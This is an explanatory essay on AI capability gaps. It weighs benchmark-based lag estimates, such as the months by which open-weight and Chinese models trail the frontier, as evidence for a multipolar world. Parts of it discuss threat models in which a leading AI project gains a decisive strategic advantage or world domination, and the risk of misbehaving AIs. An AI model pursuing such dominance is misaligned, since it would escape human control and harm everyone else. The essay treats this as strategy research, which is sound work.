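# AI capability gaps and diffusion as evidence for a multipolar world

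## What a multipolar AI world is and how capability gaps bear on it

In the debate over advanced AI, a multipolar world is one in which several independent actors, such as companies, governments or alliances, hold AI of comparable power and none can impose its will on the rest. The opposite extreme is a world with one dominant actor. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a singleton, meaning a world order with a single decision-making agency at the global level. A singleton need not be a tyranny, since Bostrom's definition also covers a world democracy and even a set of strong, self-enforcing global norms.

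Which of these worlds comes about depends partly on how far the best AI is ahead of the next best. The frontier is the highest level of AI capability that anyone has reached at a given date. The developer or country at the frontier is the leader, and those behind it are followers. A leader several years ahead might be able to act without much regard for its followers, but if five developers are within weeks of each other, each can soon do whatever the others can. People arguing about AI risk therefore often cite figures on the size of the gap.

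### Training, weights, benchmarks and compute

The leading AI models are neural networks, which are very large collections of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine what output the model gives for an input. In training, a program adjusts the weights a little at a time over enormous quantities of text and practice tasks to improve the model's output. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file and enough hardware can run the model.

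Developers of closed models keep the model files to themselves and sell access through their own service or a partner's. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and alter it, including by removing its safeguards. (Journalists and executives often call such models "open source".) Muse Glimmer, which Meta released in August 2026, is a recent example. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that it can run on a personal computer. Meta cannot recall the copies that people have downloaded. An open release therefore spreads an ability widely in one step, but only up to the level of the released model, which may be well below its developer's best.

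Nearly every published comparison of leaders and followers is based on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Bostrom doubted that we can infer much about consequences from such scores. He wrote that if we learned that some future AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would still have no idea what it could do, because it might be a bundle of special-purpose tricks for solving intelligence-test questions.

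Compute is the computing power available for training models, running experiments and running the finished models, although this last use is easy to overlook. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects that the hardware used to train a sufficiently powerful model could afterwards run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. If two actors have the same model weights but one owns a thousand times as many chips, their benchmark scores will be identical, but the one with more chips can run a thousand times as many copies.

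### The optimistic argument

The hopeful reading of small gaps can be laid out as three premises:

1. Several independent actors hold AI of comparable capability.
2. Actors whose AI gets similar test scores have similar power in the world.
3. Both of these stay true while AI does a growing share of the research that improves AI.

If all three hold, no actor pulls far enough ahead to dominate the rest.

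The preference for many AIs over one is older than the current industry. In a 2007 talk at Stanford, which a commenter transcribed in the discussion under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro granted that humans would be too slow to monitor advanced AIs but thought that "AIs could monitor AIs" within a constitution that all of them had an interest in upholding. Elon Musk gave a similar reason for founding OpenAI in 2015. In an interview that Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open* reproduces, he posed the choice as many AIs or a small number and said, "We think probably many is good." Both men were talking about what people should build, and they had no ranking of rival models to cite.

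In August 2025, David Sacks posted the most explicit version of the argument from data for a multipolar AI world. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) identifies him as White House special adviser for AI and crypto. The economist Tyler Cowen reprinted the post with approval in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025). Sacks wrote that "the leading models are clustering around similar performance benchmarks", with companies leapfrogging each other at every release, whereas pessimists had predicted that the leading model would improve itself and pull far ahead of the others. He quoted the investor Balaji Srinivasan, who expected "a balance of power between various human/AI fusions" in place of one dominant system. The technology writer Ramez Naam made a similar case in *Common AI Narratives are Wrong (Video and Part 1)* (2026). He counted four changes at the top of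 the leaderboard in four weeks of late 2025, estimated that open-weight models were perhaps three months behind the best closed ones, and added that no company had shown it could turn a lead into faster progress.

Naam's last observation matters most for the third premise, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Sacks reasons that leapfrogging should be impossible once a self-improving model has taken off. That seems right, so the leapfrogging is good evidence that no such takeoff had happened by the summer of 2025, but much weaker evidence about what a takeoff would do to the cluster. Sacks acknowledged in the same post that the AI race "is highly dynamic so this could change."

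Small capability gaps are evidence of how many contenders there are, but they don't show that the contenders would restrain each other or that everyone would be safe. People who expect such restraint have mostly argued for it by analogy. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the fullest case in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026), which proposes "balance of power as the foundation of safety". Zuckerberg wrote that one person with a superintelligent lawyer would have an unfair advantage in court even when wrong on the merits, but that if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is now. He also argued that one person with a superhuman hacking AI could break into almost anything, but that if everyone had one, the same systems would find and repair the weaknesses first.

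In the court analogy, a fair result depends on a judge to decide the case and a state to enforce the judgment, and having two equally matched lawyers provides neither. The security analogy depends on defence being at least as easy as attack. Amodei doubts that this will always hold, and warns that where a technology favours the attacker, a small fraction of misbehaving AIs could do great damage even if many well-behaved ones opposed them. Amodei also questions whether AIs would be independent, as the first premise assumes. Developers across the industry share training methods, and the world's AI systems might all derive from a very small number of base models, so their safeguards could fail together. Matt Lane of the digital-rights group Fight for the Future, who favours open models, raised a commercial version of this concern with Chan and Ortutay, saying that if everyone ends up running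 Meta's models, only Meta benefits.

Zuckerberg's argument is also hard to reconcile with the second premise. In an earlier version, which Time reported in 2024, he held that when everyone has similar generations of models, governments and institutions with more compute can check bad actors with less. He repeats the point in the 2026 essay, where defenders draw "significantly more intelligence from the same models". On this account, safety depends on some actors having more power than others even though their models are alike. That may well be how things would work, but then similar models do not mean similar power, and the outcome depends heavily on who owns the compute. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, told Time in reply that not all large actors are benevolent.

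### How long a lead has to be

Bostrom's fifth chapter offers a way to judge when a gap is dangerous. A project has a decisive strategic advantage when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Whether a frontrunner gets one depends on how long its lead over the next project is and how long it takes to go from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond any human, a transition Bostrom calls the takeoff. A lead may be decisive if it is long compared with the takeoff, but probably not if it is short.

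The length of a lead does not by itself show how close the follower will be when the leader finishes, because that also depends on how long the climb in capability takes. Suppose the lead is six months. If the climb takes ten years, the follower has completed nine and a half years of it when the leader finishes, and the two are still nearly equal. If the climb takes three months, the leader finishes three months before the follower starts.

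At intermediate takeoff speeds, the outcome depends on how the pace of progress changes along the way. Bostrom considers a takeoff that lasts a year, with the leader again six months ahead, so the two projects' takeoffs overlap for six months. Suppose it takes nine months to reach the crossover point, where the AI contributes more to its own improvement than all the people working on it, and only three more to reach superintelligence. The leader then reaches superintelligence at month 12, while the follower, which started at month 6, does not reach the crossover until month 15. Bostrom compares the projects to cyclists whose gap widens when the first passes the top of a hill and starts down, and judges that the leader would gain a decisive strategic advantage.

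To estimate realistic leads, Bostrom tabulated six technology races of the twentieth century, chiefly between the United States and the Soviet Union. The longest lag, about 60 months, was for missiles that carry several independently aimed warheads. The Soviet atomic bomb came about 49 months after the American one, and the first American in space followed the first Soviet by about one month. Bostrom calls the figures very approximate. One reason is that a lag depends on which achievements count as equivalent. The lag for the hydrogen bomb is 36 months if one counts from the American bomb to the Soviet test of 1955, in which fusion supplied most of the energy, but only about a year if the partial Soviet design of 1953 counts.

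Lags of a few months to a few years are longer than a takeoff lasting days or weeks and shorter than one lasting decades. We therefore can't tell from past lags whether the AI world will be multipolar without knowing how long takeoff will last.

Imitation helps followers catch up, since they can copy what they see and benefit from merely knowing that something is possible. Bostrom adds that this effect need not grow stronger as the gap widens, because a follower who falls too far behind may be unable to absorb the leader's advances, and a sufficiently dominant leader might stop leaks or sabotage its rivals. More contenders should mean a smaller gap between the first two, but if finishing times follow a bell curve, the expected gap shrinks very slowly as the field grows. Most strategic technologies have also had only a handful of serious competitors.

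Some readers thought the test set the bar for danger too low. Commenters on KatjaGrace's post discussed a rough calculation that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need about a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that a 1,000-fold rise would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries, and he thought others were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to start seizing theirs. He agreed that a very fast change could be decisive, especially if it took most of the world by surprise. Another commenter objected that a team could dominate the world without outproducing it, since superiority over the main armies might be enough. The required multiple is also inversely proportional to the starting budget, and today's leading developers spend far more than a billion dollars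 a year.

A leader may also choose not to use its advantage. Bostrom notes that the United States may have held a decisive military advantage during its four years as the only nuclear power, yet it did not try to conquer the world, partly because the consequences of trying would have been appalling. This is probably the best historical reason for optimism. But Bostrom argues that the consequences become less severe as the technological lead grows, and that a country able to disarm all others without bloodshed would be much more tempted to try.

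People who expect AI to reach superintelligence quickly attach more importance to small leads. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicts in Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* that superintelligence will bring "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". Zuckerberg trusts in a balance of power, but he also treats short leads between countries as important. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) quotes a warning from his essay that slowing American releases "even by a month" could add significant risk to American leadership.

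### What would support or weaken each premise

The first premise would gain support if followers kept matching the leader's released models within months, on questions they could not have trained on, and if the top position changed hands among several developers. A wider gap on secret questions than on public ones would count against it, as would signs that leaders keep much stronger models unreleased. Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, would be mixed evidence. If followers stay close largely this way, the gap stays small as long as the leader sells access to its best models, but the leader could widen it by stopping.

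The second premise depends mostly on resources. It gains support if actors with near-equal scores also have near-equal compute, revenue and use, and if models with equal scores do equally well at long real-world tasks. It would be doubtful if one or two actors could run many times more copies of their models than everyone else, even if the scores were close.

Evidence on the third premise is the hardest to interpret, because a lag can stay constant in months while the gap in capability grows. If followers stay six months behind while automated research speeds up progress until six months covers what used to take three years, they end up as far behind in capability as a three-year laggard once was. A lag that shrinks about as fast as progress accelerates would support the premise. So would proof that followers get as much help from AI in their research as the leader does, for instance because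 they can rent or download tools nearly as good. Large speed-ups inside the leading companies, from models that nobody outside can use, would weaken the premise.

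## How a lead is measured in months

Analysts estimate a lead in months indirectly. They choose tests, combine each model's results into a score, date each model, and convert the difference in scores into a length of time. Every step leaves room for judgment. One analyst's estimates for the Chinese model Kimi K3, released in July 2026, ranged from about five weeks to eleven months.

### One scale from many tests

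A single benchmark can measure the gap between models for only a short time. When it is new, most models score near zero, and within a few years (sometimes a few months) the best ones score near the maximum, so it no longer distinguishes between them. Developers then switch to harder tests, and few people run the old models on those. Comparing a trailing model from 2026 with the best models of 2024 therefore requires some way of linking scores from different tests.

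Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this with a method close to item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. It estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests at the same time. Their formula is

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

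where $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$ and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A more capable model should score above that, and a less capable one below it.

The slope sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. The research organisation Epoch AI maintains an index built on this formula, and its *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. If a model improves from 140 to 150 on Epoch's scale, its score should rise from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a steep one. So a raw percentage gap is a poor measure of how far apart two models are unless one also knows the slope and where on the curve the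 two scores lie.

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their program started with every capability and difficulty at zero, then adjusted them and the slopes until the predicted scores came as close as possible to the real ones. Models that took several tests link those tests together. If one group took tests A and B, and another took B and C, the results on B put all three tests and both groups on one scale. The fit uses no release dates, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

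The zero and the unit of this scale are arbitrary. Adding five to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving every slope. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. In the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the public version that Epoch keeps up to date, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the ECI uses 41 benchmarks. The current fitting method produces a range of plausible values for each model as well as a best estimate.

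Because Epoch AI estimates all the models' scores together, new results can change the scores of models that nobody has retested. In its May 2026 scores, Gemini 3.1 Pro led GPT-5.3 Codex by 156.6 to 155.9, but in a later table it trailed by 154.6 to 156.2. These differences are well within the margins of error, but a lag can change by weeks when two neighbouring models swap places.

The formula also assumes that a single number describes a model. This works better than one might expect, but Ho and colleagues found exceptions. Claude models did better than predicted on a software benchmark and worse on one that uses images. Their method also uses the average score for a whole benchmark, whereas true item response theory uses the result on each question. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would therefore double its weight without changing the questions or answers.

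### Weighted averages, working hours and votes

The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) uses a simpler measure, the Intelligence Index, which is a weighted average of tests with weights the company chooses. In version 4.1, in use when Kimi K3 appeared, the largest weights went to GDPval-AA, a set of professional work tasks (20%), Terminal-Bench, in which models work through a computer's command line (16%), and a set of banking tasks (14%). Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, had 12%, and six smaller components made up the rest. No component was devoted to mathematics.

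In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) objects that agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of this index, and that the average ignores how hard each test is. He treats the index as a measure of everyday usefulness and prefers the ECI for general capability. The simpler index does have the advantage of consistent testing. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* requires identical conditions for all models, whereas many of the scores behind the ECI come from outside sources that set up their tests differently.

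The index also changes. Version 5.0.1 averages nine tests in four equally weighted categories, and GDPval-AA, once the heaviest component, no longer counts. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that even a minor update in August, which upgraded its grading models, raised scores slightly. A lag calculated from this index should therefore use scores from the same version for both models.

METR, a research group that tests AI agents, expresses capability in human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, timed on people, at which the model succeeds half the time. As Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out, the statistics are nearly the same as Epoch's:

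$$P(\text{success})=\sigma\big(\alpha\,(\log h-\log t)\big)$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs for the task and $h$ is the model's time horizon. The logarithm of $h$ replaces capability, and the logarithm of $t$ replaces difficulty. METR can measure a task's difficulty by timing people, while Epoch has to infer it from the models' results, but METR's tasks are narrower, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The two measures agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that a model's capability score explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of its time horizon, and Epoch AI's *FAQ* equates a gain of 5 ECI points with roughly one doubling of the horizon.

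A fourth approach asks people which of two models' answers they prefer and computes ratings from the votes, as in chess. On the usual Elo formula, the chance that A beats B is

$$P(A\text{ wins})=\frac{1}{1+10^{(S_B-S_A)/400}}$$

where $S_A$ and $S_B$ are the two ratings. The voting site Arena gave Kimi K3 a rating of 1,679 for front-end code, meaning the visible part of websites, against 1,631 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, as The Decoder reported. If Arena's ratings follow the usual formula, voters would prefer K3's page about 57% of the time. That puts K3 in first place, but it is a modest preference for one kind of product. Epoch leaves such ratings out of the ECI because its formula needs scores between 0 and 1.

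### From a score to a date

Analysts nearly always date a model by its public release, but its developer has it for some time before that. Anthropic's staff could use Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April. Scaling01 suspects that American developers' lead is about a month longer than release dates show, because they spend longer on safety testing. The calculation also leaves out any stronger model that a company has not disclosed.

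With scores and dates in hand, one can ask about the lag in two directions. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the frontier stood where the follower stands today. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will need to reach today's frontier. Suppose that both sides improve along straight lines, that the follower is $g$ points behind, and that the leader gains $s_L$ points a year and the follower $s_F$. Then

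$$\text{backward-looking lag}=\frac{g}{s_L},\qquad \text{forward-looking lag}=\frac{g}{s_F}$$

If the follower is 7 points behind and the leader gains 14 points a year, the leader was at the follower's current level six months ago. This is the backward-looking lag, and it is what people usually mean when they quote a lag, because it relies on past data. If the follower gains only 10 points a year, it will need more than eight months to reach the leader's current level, but that figure is a forecast. Once the follower reaches that level, anyone can check how long it took, and that time is then an ordinary backward-looking lag.

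Two models rarely have exactly the same score, so the lag depends on which earlier model the follower is compared with. The newest frontier model that scores below the follower gives too long a lag, and the next one up gives too short a lag, so the true figure lies between the two. Another method is to draw a trend line through each side's best models and measure how many months apart the lines are. Scaling01 prefers trend lines because they depend less on any single release and can show whether the gap is growing. But the result depends on the shape of line one chooses, and a smooth line will hide a sudden jump.

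For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model then available and found the latest date on which the frontier model of the time was not significantly better. It refitted the index many times on resampled data and counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the refits. The average lag between the two dates was four months. It rose to six months when Epoch AI required the open model's best estimate to be strictly higher. One drawback of the 5% rule is that noisier scores produce shorter lags, because they make it harder to show that the frontier model was significantly better.

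### The case of Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, with 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted K3's win in Arena's front-end coding test with earlier estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. The US government's AI testing centre had made its own assessment in April. After the Axios article, Scaling01 calculated the lag in several ways.

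| Scale and direction | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, backward | Adjacent models | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis index, backward | Trend lines | 2.9 |
| ECI, backward | Adjacent models | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| ECI, backward | Trend lines | 6.1 |
| ECI, forward to Claude Mythos Preview | Moonshot's own trend | 8.6 |
| ECI, forward to Claude Mythos Preview | Trend of the Chinese company Z.ai | 8.8 |
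| ECI, forward to Claude Mythos Preview | Trend of all leading Chinese models | 11.0 |

The first row uses scores and release dates. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) gives the model a score of 57. Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 56, came out 49 days (1.6 months) before K3, and Claude Fable 5, which scored 60, came out 37 days (1.2 months) before it. The trend lines gave a longer lag, apparently because they average K3 with the weaker Chinese models that preceded it. Scaling01 left open whether K3 was an outlier or the start of a faster trend.

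K3 had no ECI score yet, so scaling01 first predicted one from its Artificial Analysis score. Artificial Analysis scores stop at 100 and ECI has no upper limit, so the relation between them is curved. Applying the inverse of $\sigma$ to the Artificial Analysis scores straightened it and cut the average error by 37%, giving a prediction of 158.3. After Epoch published its first test results for K3, scaling01 used these and other benchmark scores to calculate a preliminary ECI of 155.5, with a 90% range of 153.9 to 158.2. That is just above GPT-5.3 Codex, which OpenAI had released 161 days earlier, and below GPT-5.4 Pro, released 133 days earlier. Converted to months, those two gaps give the bracket of 4.4 to 5.3.

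The extra three months or so relative to the first index come from the choice of tests. Epoch's results included FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and the Artificial Analysis index did not. According to The Decoder, K3 scored about 39% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, while some models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored close to 90%. K3 finished two points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the Artificial Analysis index, but behind it in Epoch's later table, 157.3 to 158.7.

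The ECI lag increases to 6.1 months when measured using trend lines. The blogger thezvi observed in *On Kimi K3* that K3's preliminary ECI was exactly on the Chinese trend line. If so, the extra time must come from the American trend line, which passed K3's score in mid-January, more than three weeks before GPT-5.3 Codex was released.

The forward-looking figures are longer still, partly because they estimate when Chinese models will match a different target, Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic had given only selected organisations access to the model and had published its score only on its own variant of the index. Scaling01 converted that score to an ECI of about 161, with a range of 158 to 166. The trend line through all the leading Chinese models reaches 161 in March 2027, eleven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, with a 90% range of 8.7 to 14.4 months. Moonshot's and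 Z.ai's own trend lines are steeper and reach it in late December 2026. These lags count from April, so more than three months had already passed when K3 appeared, and on Moonshot's trend a little over five months remained. The backward-looking bracket excludes Mythos Preview because K3 scored far below it.

Epoch AI later gave K3 an official ECI of 157.3, nearly two points above the preliminary figure but still between the same two OpenAI models. The 90% range ran from 154.7 to 159.7. At the bottom of that range, the newest frontier model K3 had matched would be Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, which makes the lag nearly eight months. At the top, it would be GPT-5.4 Pro, which makes the lag 4.4 months. This calculation ignores the uncertainty in the American models' scores. The data are not precise enough to give a single model's lag to a tenth of a month.

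### Lewis's objection to points

Lewis, who wrote with support from the research organisation Forethought, raises a more basic problem. Saying how large an advance is requires an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, on which each unit represents the same amount. Lewis argues that no existing measure of AI capability is an interval scale.

A score is evidence of capability only if it reflects what the test measures and what the test measures reflects the capability we care about. If one student answers six out of ten questions correctly on a maths test and another answers four, the first is probably better at maths, but it would be absurd to conclude that she is 50% better. We can use scores to rank capability reasonably well, but the size of a gap in scores would match the size of the gap in capability only if both relationships were almost perfect.

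Head-to-head ratings have proper units, since a given difference in rating always means the same odds of winning. But they measure only how often a model wins, so one that beats another 99.9% of the time in coding contests is not necessarily a thousand times better at coding.

In the ECI, the S-shaped curve sets the spacing between models. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of capability and going from 50% to 88% counts as two, only because of the shape of $\sigma$. The data do not single out this curve, since a straight line cut off at 0 and 100% fit just as well when Ho and colleagues tried it (the share of variance explained was 0.868, against 0.864 for the S-curve). Without the assumption that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape, the data determine only the order of the models.

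Time horizons are measured in minutes, but treating each added minute as an equal gain in capability leads to strange results. METR's 50% horizon was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that one update would have been a larger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty. If so, the logarithm of the horizon would be a more sensible measure of capability, though METR's measurements don't require that choice.

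The problem affects common claims, such as Epoch AI's report that the best ECI score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. Epoch AI cited a similar acceleration in METR's data. Lewis offers another explanation. Many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and reasoning appeared around then, just as developers were building models that are good at these tasks. He calculates that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about one and a half times as steep as earlier ones. METR's suite also joins a set of very short tasks to a set of longer ones, and the acceleration in its data begins near where the two sets meet. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, and a real acceleration would be consistent with it too.

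Epoch says in its FAQ that the ECI is linear in the sense that a ten-point gain should be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale, but that other things we care about need not change linearly with it. Lewis replies that the spacing is equal only by stipulation. He seems right in principle, but the point matters less in practice than his argument might suggest. He grants that changing the curve would leave the broad picture much the same, and that people can often tell a large difference from a small one without an exact scale.

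Most of this does not affect the lag in months. If we stretched some parts of the ECI scale and squeezed others without changing the order of the models, K3 would still be between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro. Their release dates would not change either, so the bracket would still be 4.4 to 5.3 months. A claim that the lag has grown from three months to five is equally safe, provided that the order of the models is right on both occasions.

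A gap in points, unlike a gap in months, depends on how the scale is spaced. Suppose the leader goes from 150 to 160 while the follower goes from 145 to 152. The gap widens from 5 points to 8. But suppose each point above 150 is worth half as much as a point below it. On the corrected scale, the leader finishes at 155 and the follower at 151, so the gap narrows from 5 to 4. The models are the same in both cases, and we could not tell from the benchmark scores which scale is right.

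The same objection partly applies to trend lines and forecasts, because a straight line on one scale is a curve on another. Scaling01's trend lines for the two countries met in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never met on the ECI. The adjacent-model bracket is cruder than the trend estimate but relies on fewer assumptions, which is a good reason to report it first.

Ordering models also has a weakness, which the K3 case shows better than Lewis's argument does. The two indexes disagreed about the lag because they ranked the models differently, so changing the units would not reconcile them. K3 led in front-end code but trailed badly in mathematics. Whether it had matched a given American model overall depends on how much each skill should count, so an estimate of the lag in one kind of work is often easier to defend than an estimate of the lag in general capability.

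The third premise of the optimistic argument needs more than a ranking of models. Without the assumption that Lewis disputes, index points cannot show whether a lag that stays the same number of months now contains more progress than before. Quantities with their own units, such as the hours of research work a model saves or the number of networks it can break into, are more useful here.

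## What broad benchmark records show about open-weight and Chinese models

Several analysts have compiled records, going back to 2023 or 2024, of how far open-weight and Chinese models trail the frontier. These records help test the first premise of the optimistic argument, that several actors hold AI of comparable capability. Estimates of the lag range from about two months to well over a year, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the analysts measure it.

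### The average lag of open models

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged closed ones by an average of three months since January 2023 (3.5 before rounding, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3). It measured how many months later the best open models reached each score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) than the best closed models did. An open model counted as having caught up if its score was not significantly lower. By this measure, DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, with a score of 125 against 126. The average gap in score was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14.

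On Epoch's scores, the gap between open-weight and closed models closed in July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which matched the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The gap reopened in September, when OpenAI released o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

Epoch AI measured the gap again in May 2026, using the day-by-day count that gave a lag of four months, or six if ties do not count as catching up. The average gap was 8 points, with an interval of 7 to 11.

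The four-month and 8-point estimates of the gap do not fit together well. Epoch AI also found that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace an 8-point gain takes nearly seven months. Epoch compares the gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The mismatch comes from the generous rule on ties, so six months seems the better estimate for early 2026.

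Epoch describes the May gap as slightly larger than the October one, but this is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind. The May gap of four months is well inside the October interval. The October average also covers almost three years and gives each ECI point equal weight, while the May average covers five months and gives each day equal weight.

Epoch thinks the May figure could understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and leading developers keep some models unreleased. In October, it worried that the latest part of its record might overstate the gap, because several new open models had too few results to receive a score.

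### The average lag of Chinese models

To compare countries, Epoch AI used a similar day-by-day count but treated scores within one point as equal. Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. Every model at the frontier during that period was American.

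The newest models in that comparison are from December 2025, when no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 did so in January 2026. Applying the same rule to Epoch's May 2026 scores gives a lag of just over six months. The best Chinese model on 28 May was Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6, and the American frontier had passed that level when Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. For Kimi K3, in July, scaling01 put the lag on the ECI between 4.4 and 5.3 months, near the low end of the historical range but not below it.

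Stanford University's annual AI Index, by contrast, found that the gap in model performance between the US and China "has effectively closed", according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026). The index put Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026 and reported that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025.

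A percentage like this does not measure the lag in time. On the ECI, 2.7% of 150 is 4 points, or about three and a half months of progress at the recent pace, but even that conversion is arbitrary because the ECI has no natural zero. The claim about trading the lead does conflict with Epoch's finding, another case of two measures ranking the same models differently.

### Why a lag grows between releases

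The most recent record is *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026). It measures the time from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high as an open-weight model to when the open-weight model's weights became public. The scores come from the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes as an item response theory estimate of general capability, so the index is closer in design to the ECI than to the company's weighted average.

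Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. It scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. When Raschka made his count on 3 December, K3.1 Pro was still the best open model, but its lag had grown to 93 days. A released model keeps its score, so its lag grows by one day every day until someone releases a better open model, and then the lag drops to that of the new model.

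Amazon Ergo, the best American open model, scored 323 and was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December. By 3 December it was 177 days behind, which was 84 days further behind than K3.1 Pro. The gap between the two is 111 days if we measure each model at its own release, because by 3 December K3.1 Pro's lag had grown by 29 days since release and Ergo's by only two.

The lag between open models and the frontier grows between open releases and drops at each new one. If a new best open model comes out every four months and is always two months behind on its first day, the lag climbs from two months to six, then drops back to two. It averages four months, although open models are neither gaining nor losing ground. Someone who publishes a figure just after a release will report two months, while someone who publishes just before the next one will report six. Most headlines appear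 just after a release, when the lag is smallest.

New closed models, however, do not affect the count. Claude Fable 5.2 led on 3 December with 368, 31 points above K3.1 Pro. If it had scored 340 or 500, the lag would still have been 93 days. A sudden leap by the leader appears in this kind of record only later, when open models take unusually long to reach the new level.

### Are open models catching up faster each time?

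Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that a single long trend hides a cycle. A closed developer makes a breakthrough and jumps ahead, the others work out what it did and close the gap, and then the next breakthrough comes. They divide the history of language models into three eras and test each era's models on benchmarks typical of the time. They set the era's best result on each benchmark to 100, and a model's composite score is the plain average of its results. They then measure how long open models took to match the first closed model of each era.

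| Era | Tests | First closed model | Open model that matched it | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling (2022–2024) | School maths, short coding problems, trivia, multiple-choice knowledge | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | About 17 |
| Reasoning (2024–2025) | Harder tests, including competition maths and Humanity's Last Exam | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 8.5 |
| Agentic (since 2025) | Command-line work, web research, banking tasks, software engineering | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 |
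| Agentic, alternative start | The same | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 |

The 17 months run from March 2023, when GPT-3.5 Turbo launched for developers. The initial gap also shrank. Llama 2, the first open model to approach the frontier, scored 39.9 against GPT-3.5 Turbo's 75.7, almost 36 points lower, while DeepSeek-R1 started only 12 points behind o1. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era and call the pattern "remarkably consistent".

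Three eras provide only two ratios, and both depend on which model is taken to start each era. Cloutier and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the best model at a given time is subjective, and say they picked the tests by "a combination of personal taste and popularity". If the agentic era starts with GPT-5.2, which did better on their tests than Opus 4.5, the catch-up time fell by about 30% rather than by half.

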